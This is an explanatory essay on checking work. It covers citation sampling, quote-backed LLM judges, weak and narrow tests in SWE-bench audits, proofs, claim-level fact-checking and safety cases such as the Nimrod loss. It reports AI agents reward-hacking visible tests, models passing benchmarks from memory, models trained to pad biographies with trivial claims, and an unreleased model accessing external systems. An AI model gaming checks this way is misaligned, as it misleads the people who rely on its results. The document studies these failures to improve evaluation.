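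These figures hold only if the reviewer selects citations at random. A reviewer who always opens the first five sources, or the five that are free to read, will miss the weak ones if the author has put them elsewhere. The reviewer should choose the sample after receiving the memo, so that the author can't prepare for it. It still makes sense to check the claims that the conclusion depends on most and spend the remaining time on a random sample of the others.

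Sampling deters invented citations much better when there is a penalty beyond replacing them. Suppose finding a real source takes half an hour, so an author who invents four of 40 citations saves two hours. A reviewer who checks five of the 40 will find an average of 0.5 invented citations (5 × 4/40). If the author only has to replace those the reviewer finds, this will take about 15 minutes on average, so inventing citations still saves time.

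But if one bad citation gets the whole memo sent back, and the author loses ten hours as a result, the expected loss is 43% of ten hours, or 4.3 hours, which is more than the author saves by inventing citations. With these numbers, any penalty above about 4.7 hours would outweigh the time saved.

Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because an author may have unknowingly copied a false reference from a database or reference manager. This is careless rather than fraudulent, and it seems to be common. In Xu's survey, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them.

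A penalty can also lead authors to cite less, since fewer citations mean fewer chances to be caught. To prevent this, the reviewer should sample claims instead of citations and fail any claim that needs a source but lacks one.

Sampling is a poor way to find references that don't exist. The median paper in the language technology study had 39 references, almost as many as the memo, and about two-thirds of the papers with suspicious references had only one or two. If one of 39 references is invented, checking five at random will find it about 13% of the time. A program can check whether all 39 exist, so people can investigate the ones it flags and check whether a sample of the references support the claims they're cited for.

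### Asking the reviewer for evidence

Reviewers can be required to cite evidence too. When an LLM judge gives an essay high marks for its use of sources, a person reading the score can't tell what the judge found. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RULERS that makes the judge quote the text that supports its marks.

An LLM first turns the rubric into a checklist, which stays the same for every essay. The judge then marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and supports its marks with short quotations, each with its sentence number. A program checks that the quoted words appear in that sentence. Finally, a statistical model uses 200 human-scored examples to convert the marks into scores on the human scale.

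On 7,421 student essays, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 0.708 agreement with human scores when it used RULERS, compared with 0.458 when it scored directly from the rubric. The metric is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which large disagreements count much more than small ones. The final conversion step in RULERS accounts for part of the gain, because applying it to the direct scores raised their agreement to 0.541.

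To isolate the effect of the quotations, Hong and colleagues removed that step and kept the rest.

| Material | Full method | Without quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.708 | 0.683 |
| Summaries | 0.398 | 0.374 |
| Essays by English learners | 0.529 | 0.509 |
| Text written from data | 0.614 | 0.561 |

Quotations seem to help a little. The gains were between 0.02 and 0.05 on all four collections, but each is small compared with its statistical uncertainty, and the judges were older models.

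The stronger reason to require quotations is that a person can check them quickly. If the judge praises an essay's evidence but quotes a sentence that contains none, a reader can easily see the mistake. The program can't catch this mistake because it only checks that the quoted words appear in the essay.

Quotations also work better for checking that an essay includes something than for checking that it doesn't. A judge can quote the sentence that makes a required point, but no quotation can prove that an essay contains no false claims. When a quotation can't settle a criterion, RULERS allows the judge to express lower confidence or refer the essay to a person.

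### Exact quotations and paraphrases

Authors can support a claim with the exact words of a source or with a paraphrase. If the source is available, a program can quickly search it for an exact quotation, so an invented quotation is easy to catch. Checking a paraphrase requires judging whether it means the same thing as the source, and LLM judges make mistakes at this.

Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 3.8% of the passages that AI-Q copied word for word from web pages, and in 62% to 71% of the sentences in the notes it wrote in its own words. But the notes combined several documents, while each passage came from only one, and the notes could fail in more ways, such as by omitting a citation. In MS-Agent, where both the copied passages and the rewritten summaries came from single documents, the summaries had fewer mistakes (0.9% versus 6.4%). Combining sources may therefore cause more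 mistakes than paraphrasing does.

In a direct test, AI-Q's report-writing component received the copied passages instead of the notes. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, while the general quality score barely changed. The test had only 50 questions, so these gains are uncertain. Telling the system not to use uncited information produced nearly the same gain in recall.

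An exact quotation can still mislead. If a paper says "we found no evidence that the drug reduces deaths," an author can quote "the drug reduces deaths," and a program that checks the quotation will find a perfect match. The mistakes in the copied passages were similar, because the passages had lost necessary context. Requiring the whole sentence, or the sentences around it, makes this harder to do and easier to notice.

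Some claims can't be supported by quoting a single passage. A memo might say that most studies of remote work found higher output, a conclusion that draws on many papers and may not appear in any of them. The author can quote each study's result, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the list of studies is complete.

Where quotation is possible, its main benefit may be the time it saves the reviewer. If the exact passage cuts the time to check a citation from 4 minutes to 2, a reviewer with 30 minutes can check 15 of the memo's 40 citations instead of 7. The chance of finding at least one of the four bad citations rises from 55% to 86%.

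## Requiring tests that can be run

A verdict backed by a citation or an exact quotation still depends on how the reviewer interprets that evidence. A test replaces that interpretation with an observed result. It supplies an input, states the correct output and compares that output with what the work produces. Two reviewers who run the same test should get the same verdict, however polished or clumsy the work looks.

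Whoever writes the test must still judge which inputs to try and which outputs count as right. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which discusses software written by AI agents, distinguishes the requirement (what people need), the written specification and the program. A test compares the program with the specification on a small sample of inputs. It can't show that the specification captures what people need.

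### Weak tests and narrow tests

A test is too weak if incorrect work can pass it. Suppose a specification requires a function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and the only test checks that the list 2, 4, 6 gives 4. A function that returns the middle number would pass, and so would one that always returns 4.

Suppose the specification also says that the function must not crash on an empty list, and a second test checks for the message "No data." This test is too narrow, because a function that returns "List is empty" would fail it despite meeting the specification.

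*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example of a narrow test from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to stop a date field from crashing when someone submitted an enormous year. One reasonable fix was to return the submitted values, as the field already did for other invalid dates, but the test accepted only the text "0-0-0," which was not in the task description.

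Weak tests are easier to expose than tests that are too narrow. One wrong program that passes proves that a test is weak. A program that fails may be wrong, so to show that the test is too narrow, someone has to compare the program with the specification and conclude that it was right.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 40% of submissions are correct and always pass, and 15% of the wrong ones also pass. Out of 100 submissions, 40 correct ones and 9 of the 60 wrong ones pass, so a passing submission has a 40/49, or about 82%, chance of being correct.

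Suppose submitters can retry a wrong submission until it passes, up to five attempts in all. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of passing, 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%, of wrong submissions eventually pass. The chance that a passing submission is correct falls to 40/(40 + 33.4), or about 54.5%.

| Attempts allowed | Wrong submissions that eventually pass | All submissions that pass | Passing submissions that are correct |
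|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 49% | 82% |
| 2 | 28% | 57% | 71% |
| 5 | 56% | 73% | 55% |
| 10 | 80% | 88% | 45% |
| 20 | 96% | 98% | 41% |

The test is the same in every row, but more attempts select more strongly for wrong work that happens to pass. With enough attempts almost everything passes, and passing work is only slightly more likely than the original 40% to be correct. Someone who watched only the pass rate rise from 49% to 73% with five attempts might think the work had improved. A developer who has a model write five versions of a program and keeps one that passes is selecting in the same way.

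In real retries, unlike in this example, some authors correct their mistakes, which makes a pass stronger evidence that the work is correct. But an author who can see which test failed can also tailor the next attempt to that test, so wrong work may get through faster than it would by chance.

Narrow tests also make a pass weaker evidence that a submission is correct. If half of the correct submissions fail on the first attempt, only 20 pass alongside the 9 wrong ones, and the chance that a passing submission is correct drops from 82% to 69%. A failure becomes weaker evidence of an error too, since 20 of the 71 failing submissions are correct.

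### Audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Each task gives the model a real software project and a description of a problem with it. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to check it. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the rest of the software still works. Most tests for the new behavior come from the code change that solved the problem, so developers wrote them to confirm one particular fix.

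In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The research organization Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of those 500 were flawed. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of the 138.

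In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced details of the code that the description did not specify. One test, for example, loaded a function called "get_annotation," which the description never mentioned, so a fix that used another name failed at once. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description had not requested. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500, but the full share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Selecting tasks this way also made the audit much better at finding tests that were too narrow than tests that were too weak. A weak test lets models pass, so its task is less likely to be among those that o3 failed.

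Models can also pass narrow tests from memory. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or parts of the task description for at least some tasks, presumably from training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

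OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and confirmed that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers reviewing the same tasks, five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

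This audit did look for weak tests. The engineers named them as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken 30% of tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of them. It may have passed some because the tests were weak and others by guessing or remembering the unstated details.

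### Loosening narrow tests and adding new ones

Aggarwal and Hu tried to find narrow tests without a team of engineers. They gave two LLM judges the task description and the tests, and asked whether every correct fix by a competent developer would pass. They flagged a task when both judges answered no. This method flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier audits had found too narrow, and 4% of those known to be fine. The rate of false flags may be higher on ordinary tasks, because the "fine" group contained only tasks that nearly all the leading submissions had solved.

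The judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. On Verified, the 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. To see whether the tests caused the failures, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen them, then regraded 2,186 failed fixes, of which 61% passed.

Some of those fixes may still be wrong, since loosening any test lets more fixes pass. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is better evidence of narrow tests than the 61% alone.

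Adding tests can lower scores. EvalPlus, an early example from 2023, added many more test cases to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The models' scores fell because some of the programs that had passed were wrong.

Aggarwal and Hu describe a newer project, SWE-ABS, that did the same for SWE-bench Verified. It added tests for code that the original tests never reached, and tests designed to catch plausible but wrong fixes. About 20% of the fixes that passed the original tests failed the stronger ones, and all 30 leading submissions changed rank. Weak tests can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as inflate their scores. But a new test can be too narrow, so some of the fixes that failed may have been correct.

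### Passing tests and being ready to use

A correct fix may still not be good enough to use, because a software project's maintainers also want code they can read, document and change later. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with this broader standard.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Only four had passed the tests. All four needed more tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing a passing submission would take an average of 26 minutes, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that people had taken to do the tasks.

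For the larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models without being told which submissions came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

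On that adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

Some of those fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and better tests could have caught them. Others had poor code quality, which these tests did not measure. The models also had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

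METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. It checked 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a good fix. This result is hard to reconcile with the audits, although the 27 tasks were not a random sample and the OpenAI audit covered only hard tasks. If narrow tests are as common as Aggarwal and Hu estimate, the maintainers would have accepted some of the failed fixes, and the real gap is somewhat smaller.

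### Passing the tests without meeting the specification

The agents in these studies could not see the tests. An agent writing software for a developer usually can, and it keeps revising its code until the tests pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under these conditions on 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system kernel. For each task, the agent had a specification and a set of visible tests that checked each feature separately. The researchers withheld a second set that checked the same features in combination, as the specification required.

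Nearly all the agents finished with close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the gap between the two scores was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organized its search for a solution. Letting agents search longer did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

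Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. But program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap a measure of reward hacking, which here means raising the test score without meeting the specification. They found deliberate exploits, but ordinary mistakes can also produce a gap. Suppose a program written without any attempt to exploit the tests handles each of three features correctly on 95% of inputs, and the visible tests miss the other 5%. A hidden test that needs all three features to work will pass about 86% of the time (0.95³), which leaves a gap of about 14 points. Either way, a reviewer who relies on the visible tests will overestimate how well the program works.

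In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked agents to build a software library, which is code that other programs can use. Agents without access to the tests built an incomplete library. Agents with access passed the tests but left the library unused or missing.

### When models write the tests

Good tests take time to write, so developers may want models to write them as well. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote tests for 165 applications from descriptions alone. The researchers then planted faults in working versions of the applications. The best agent's tests caught only 55% of the faults, and the tests from four of the six agents caught less than 40%. The agents seemed to understand the descriptions well enough, since programs they built from the same descriptions passed up to 93% of the reference tests.

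*SpecGuardBench* (2026) measured both kinds of error on 291 tasks. The checks that four agents wrote missed a violation of the specification on 18% to 35% of tasks, and rejected work that met the specification on 15% to 27%. Checks that caught more violations sometimes also raised more false alarms. Those written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught violations on 8 percentage points more of the tasks than those written by GLM-5.3, and raised false alarms on 8 points more.

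The risk is greater when the same agent writes the program and its tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* points out that an agent that misreads the specification will build the misreading into both. If the agent thinks a discount applies before tax when the specification says after, its tests will check for the same wrong price that its program computes, so they will all pass.

### Turning rubric criteria into code

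Tests suit software because a program produces outputs that another program can compare. Long-form text is harder to test this way. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) used LLMs to translate each rubric criterion into a short program that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Once the LLM has written the program, scoring requires no LLM, the same answer always gets the same score, and anyone who can read code can see why.

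One criterion was cogency, which is roughly how well an argument's premises support its conclusion. The program that GPT-5.5 wrote for it awards up to 10 points. An argument gets 2 points for words that signal a conclusion, such as "therefore," or for phrases such as "we should." It can earn 2 more for words that signal premises and 2 for words that link the two. It can also earn smaller amounts for signs of evidence, signs of a counterargument, overlap with the question's words, and a length of at least 40 words. Because these are all surface features, an argument with false premises can score as well as a sound one if it contains the right words.

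Dhole and colleagues tested the programs on pairs of answers in which one was supposed to be better. The nine sets of programs came from three LLMs, each with three levels of access to text-processing tools. The figures below show how often each method gave the better answer the higher score.

| Method | Health answers (255 pairs) | Arguments (94 pairs) | Chatbot answers (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
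| GPT-5.5 choosing directly | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| A smaller LLM applying the written criteria | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Best of the nine sets of programs | 53% | 91% | 75% |
| Worst of the nine sets of programs | 40% | 67% | 58% |

The best programs did about as well as GPT-5.5 on arguments, with a difference of roughly one pair. But no single set of programs was best on all three collections, so a developer would need labeled examples to know which set to use.

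The advantage over written criteria is also fragile. The smaller LLM, Qwen3-30B, gave yes-or-no verdicts, and the resulting ties counted as errors. When an even smaller model, Qwen3-14B, scored the same arguments from 1 to 10 instead, its accuracy rose from 65% to 90%.

Neither the programs nor the smaller LLM did much better than guessing on health answers. This may be partly because the criteria were general, such as accuracy and completeness, instead of the specific ones that physicians wrote for HealthBench. Accuracy is also hard to check with code. The program that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to score it deducts or withholds points for phrases such as "100% effective" and rewards phrases such as "according to." It also has a useful rule that checks whether the answer recommends urgent care when the question mentions alarming symptoms, but it cannot check whether a recommended dose is correct.

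Code works better for criteria about the form of the text, such as a word limit, a required table or a list of sections. It can also check facts if someone supplies the correct values, for example by comparing the percentages in a memo with a data file. Criteria about relevance, insight or the strength of an argument depend on meaning, and checking for a list of words is a poor substitute for judging it.

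Han and Kim, whose repaired rubrics made judges agree more with one another but not with people, also planned to move suitable criteria into code. Their editor could assign each of 75 sub-criteria to one of four simple checkers, which looked for repeated phrases, cut-off endings, formatting faults and word overlap with a source, but it assigned none. The criteria may still be programmable, since the editor had only four checkers to choose from, and Han and Kim say that their results do not test the idea. But their editor was free to leave a criterion as it was, while the LLMs in *ExecRubrics* had to write a program for every criterion, including cogency.

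The programs run quickly. The fastest set averaged 0.009 seconds per comparison, against 1.7 seconds for the smaller LLM. These times don't include checking the code, which can contain mistakes. In one program, the stated maximum score was 20, but the parts added up to 19. Dhole and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to trigger the checks without writing better answers, especially if developers use the scores in training.

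### Machine-checked proofs

A test covers only the inputs that someone tries, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. In a machine-checked proof, the author writes a statement in a formal language, then proves it in steps that a program called a proof checker can verify. If the checker works correctly, an accepted proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. The reviewer doesn't need to read the proof, which may run to thousands of lines, and can spend the time on the statement.

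The reviewer still has to confirm that the statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in which no number is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies this statement, so the checker would accept a proof that it is "correct." The statement must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

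*Who Verifies the Builder?* writes the two separate conditions for correct software as formulas:

- P ⊨ S: the program P satisfies the specification S.
- S ∧ W ⊨ R: the specification, together with assumptions W about where the program will run, guarantees the requirement R.

A proof about the program can establish the first condition. The second involves what people want and how the world works, so someone has to judge whether the formal version describes them correctly. A program that sorts names by their character codes may satisfy its specification and still put "Zebra" before "apple," because capital letters have lower codes. If users wanted ordinary alphabetical order, the specification was wrong, and proving that the program meets it would not expose the error.

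A statement can also be trivially true because its assumptions contradict each other. For example, no whole number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, so the checker will accept any conclusion about all such numbers. Contradictions in real theorems are harder to spot because the assumptions may be spread across many definitions.

Reviewers can look for these problems by trying small cases. For the sorting program, they could check whether the statement allows the output 1, 2, 3 for the input 3, 1, 2, and whether it rules out an empty list as the output. They also need to read the definitions behind the statement, because the checker uses whatever definition the author gave a word like "sorted," even if it differs from the usual one.

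## Breaking an argument into stated claims

A machine-checked proof states every assumption and every step. Few arguments outside mathematics and software allow that much precision, but an author can still list the argument's claims, give the evidence for each, and explain how the claims lead to the conclusion. A reviewer can then challenge one claim or one step at a time.

### Taking a persuasive paragraph apart

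The research memo might contain this paragraph:

> Remote work pays off. When one firm let its call-center staff work from home, they handled 12% more calls, a third fewer of them quit, and the firm saved $300,000 a year in rent. We should offer remote work in every department.

It reads well and has three precise figures. Here is the same argument as a list:

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
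| Main claim | Our company would gain by offering remote work in every department | The three claims below |
| Claim 1 | The staff handled 12% more calls at home | Call logs for six months before and after the move |
| Claim 2 | A third fewer of them quit | Resignations fell from six to four |
| Claim 3 | The firm saved $300,000 a year in rent | The old and new leases |
| Unstated assumption | Our other departments would respond as that call center did | None |

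The evidence for Claim 2 is weak, because a drop from six resignations to four could easily be chance. The last row is a bigger problem. A reviewer can look for such gaps by asking whether the main claim could be false even if all the supporting claims were true. That is possible here, because call-center staff mostly work alone, while a design team may depend on conversations in the office.

The assumption also changes how confident the reviewer should be. Suppose each of the three claims has a 90% chance of being true, the assumption has a 50% chance, and the conclusion depends on all four. If they are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 36%. A reviewer who considered only the three stated claims would put it at 73%. If remote work would pay off even without the rent savings, the 36% rises to about 41%, so the author should also state which claims the conclusion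 depends on.

The format can't guarantee any of this, because an author may not have noticed the assumption or may prefer to leave it out.

### Scoring a text by its share of supported claims

Automatic fact-checkers often use a simpler version of this design. They split a text into atomic claims and check each one, but ignore how the claims combine. Much of this work builds on a score that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced for biographies written by language models:

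FActScore = supported atomic claims / all atomic claims

A claim counts as supported if the chosen source, here Wikipedia, backs it up. A model's score is the average over all the biographies it writes, excluding requests it declines.

Whole sentences are too coarse for this purpose. ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Human checkers gave ChatGPT a score of 58.3%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version, whose estimates were within 2% of the human scores.

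The score rests on the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. The first two are reasonable for biographies and Wikipedia, but harder to defend for a research memo. Because of the third, getting someone's middle name wrong lowers the score as much as falsely claiming they have a criminal conviction.

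FActScore also doesn't penalize omissions. A model can raise its score by writing only what it is sure of or by declining difficult requests, and ChatGPT declined 14% of them. It doesn't cover reasoning either, so all three factual claims in the remote-work paragraph could pass even though they don't justify its recommendation.

### When splitting helps a fact-checker

Splitting a claim into parts is supposed to stop the true parts from hiding a false one. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a model checking a three-part claim, where strong evidence for two parts outweighs the evidence against the third.

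Checking the parts separately solves this only if the fact-checker combines the verdicts sensibly. A majority vote would still accept the claim, because two of its three parts are supported. A strict rule, which rejects the whole claim if any part fails, avoids that, but a single mistaken verdict can then reject a true claim. If a checker judges each part correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the strict rule rejects about 19% of true four-part claims (1 − 0.95⁴) and accepts about 4% of four-part claims with one false part.

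This trade-off may partly explain why splitting often fails to improve accuracy. *MiniCheck* (2024) used the strict rule on claims that typically had two to four parts. Splitting barely changed GPT-4's results and had mixed effects on smaller, specialized checkers. It also made checking two to four times as expensive, so *MiniCheck* recommends splitting only when it clearly improves accuracy.

Splitting a claim can also distract the checker. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that turning each claim about numbers into several yes-or-no questions made the verdicts less accurate, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the fact in dispute.

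Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, think studies disagree partly because they supply evidence in different ways. They split 399 complex rumors posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators then marked the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each claim.

Splitting a claim into smaller ones raised the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by about 0.06 when each small claim came with its own evidence. People had matched that evidence by hand, so the gain is probably close to a best case. Splitting didn't help when the full set of evidence was repeated after every small claim, and on another collection, where only the repeated evidence was available, it lowered the score by about 0.07.

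For the memo, this suggests that a bare list of claims is much less useful than one with evidence beside each claim. Akhter and colleagues also found that marking a doubtful part as unverified harms the final verdict less than guessing wrong.

Splitting an argument into claims can also go wrong. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that fixed splitting rules may work poorly because some passages contain many more facts than others. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a recurring error was leaving a compound statement whole and then accepting it on evidence for only part of it.

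These errors may not matter much to an overall score. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking veterinary answers, examined 120 passages and found splitting errors in 11, most commonly a slight change in meaning. Correcting the errors changed the scores of those 11 passages by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120.

### Padding with true claims

A score based on the share of supported claims rewards authors for adding claims that are certain to pass. A biography with six supported claims out of ten scores 60%. If the author adds ten statements such as "she was a person" and "she had a career," the score rises to 80% (16 of 20), although the four unsupported claims remain.

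Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models can learn to write biographies full of obvious statements or repetition. They trained Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 to do so, then scored the biographies with FActScore, both alone and with a filter they call Core.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
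| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 scored far higher for saying almost nothing than Mistral did for a normal biography. In another test, the researchers added false claims and then padding to biographies. These versions could outscore the clean ones, but not when the researchers used Core.

Core chooses which claims count before the fact-checker sees them. It starts from a list of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists," and a model estimates how likely each claim is given that list. The weight of a claim is the negative logarithm of that probability:

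weight = −log P(claim | obvious statements)

With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely gets a weight of 0.01, and one that is 5% likely gets a weight of 3. Core discards claims that follow directly from the list. If one claim implies another, it keeps at most one of the two, which removes repetition. It then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight that these rules allow, and the fact-checker scores only that set.

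The filter can also lower the scores of ordinary text. *DnDScore* (2024) reports that it changed FActScore by no more than 2% for most ways of splitting the text, and by almost 4% for one. But on medical questions, Jiang and colleagues found that Core cut the score of Mistral's normal answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Core may have removed advice that was obvious but useful. The study had no human ratings of accuracy, so it can't show which score was closer to the truth.

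Jiang and colleagues warn that Core won't stop every kind of manipulation. An author could still pad a biography with facts that are true and surprising but trivial, such as the street numbers of the subject's former homes. Surprise is a poor measure of importance, which is one reason to weight claims by the risk they pose if wrong, as *VetScore* does.

### Safety cases

Safety engineers use a fuller version of the design, called a safety case, which includes the links between claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Standards require one for railway systems and cars, and regulators increasingly expect one for medical devices.

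Many safety cases use a diagram called Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which links boxes with arrows. For an aircraft, one branch might look like this:

- **Goal:** The aircraft is acceptably safe to fly.
- **Strategy:** Show that its operators control every identified hazard.
- **Smaller goal:** Leaking fuel cannot reach a surface hot enough to ignite it.
- **Solution**, the notation's term for evidence: Inspection reports on the fuel pipes and temperature measurements from nearby ducts.
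- **Assumption:** The list of hazards is complete.

A reviewer can challenge any part of this branch, for example by asking whether the inspections covered old aircraft or whether the list omits a hazard.

Feakins and colleagues examine how safety cases should work for the most advanced AI systems. A developer might use one to decide whether to continue training a model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests. A safety case for resuming such a run would have to state which safeguards contain the model and give evidence that they work.

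### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refueling and ignited on a hot air duct. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who specialized in aviation, to investigate the wider causes, and he reported his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

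The Nimrod's safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The aerospace company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that all this produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe when it "manifestly was not."

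The review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a failure at each stage:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified." Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was both. At the handover meetings, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work.
- The project team did not read the company's reports carefully. It later rated H73 "Tolerable."
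- QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. But British Aerospace, a predecessor of BAE Systems, had modified the design in about 1979 and again in about 1989, and the air force was using the aircraft more heavily by the late 1990s. Part of the safety record therefore came from an earlier design and lighter use. A related duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004.

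Listing claims makes weak links easier to find, but reviewers still have to look for them. The structured format separated the fatal hazard from the others and marked it as unresolved, so a reviewer who simply asked for a list of open hazards should have found it. The people who approved the safety case did not make even that check.

The safety case also did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire started, and its list of hazards would not necessarily have revealed this omission. The engineers and other staff at the Nimrod's base were perhaps the people most likely to notice it, but Haddon-Cave says that they had no part in writing the safety case and that few even knew it existed.

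Haddon-Cave found similar problems in military safety cases generally. Consultants wrote long documents partly to justify their fees, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. Minor hazards received as much attention as catastrophic ones, much as FActScore gives a wrong middle name the same weight as a false claim of a criminal conviction. He also saw GSN diagrams that were yards long. A diagram's size can itself be a surface feature, and Haddon-Cave cited a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that the number of boxes is no measure of an argument's quality.

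The review called for short, readable documents, written in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. It also proposed renaming them "Risk Cases," so that authors would start from the risks instead of assuming safety. According to a presentation by UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator formed after the review, the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations but rejected the new name.

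### Confirmation bias and the missing evidence

A safety case starts from the conclusion its author wants to reach, which invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Reviewing the finished document may not correct the bias, because the author has already chosen the evidence.

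One proposed remedy is to record counter-arguments, which safety engineers call defeaters, in the safety case and answer each one. For the Nimrod, an entry might have read, "Thirty years without a fire does not show that the duct is safe, because we have since added midair refueling equipment." The project team would then have had to find evidence against this objection or admit that it had none.

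An author can undermine this remedy by recording only objections that are easy to answer, so someone else should write at least some of them. Kelly similarly warns that safety cases need people skilled at challenging assumptions as well as people who can build the argument. QinetiQ was supposed to provide independent advice, but its approval didn't require any sign that it had read the reports. Requiring it to submit specific objections would have made a failure to read them harder to hide.

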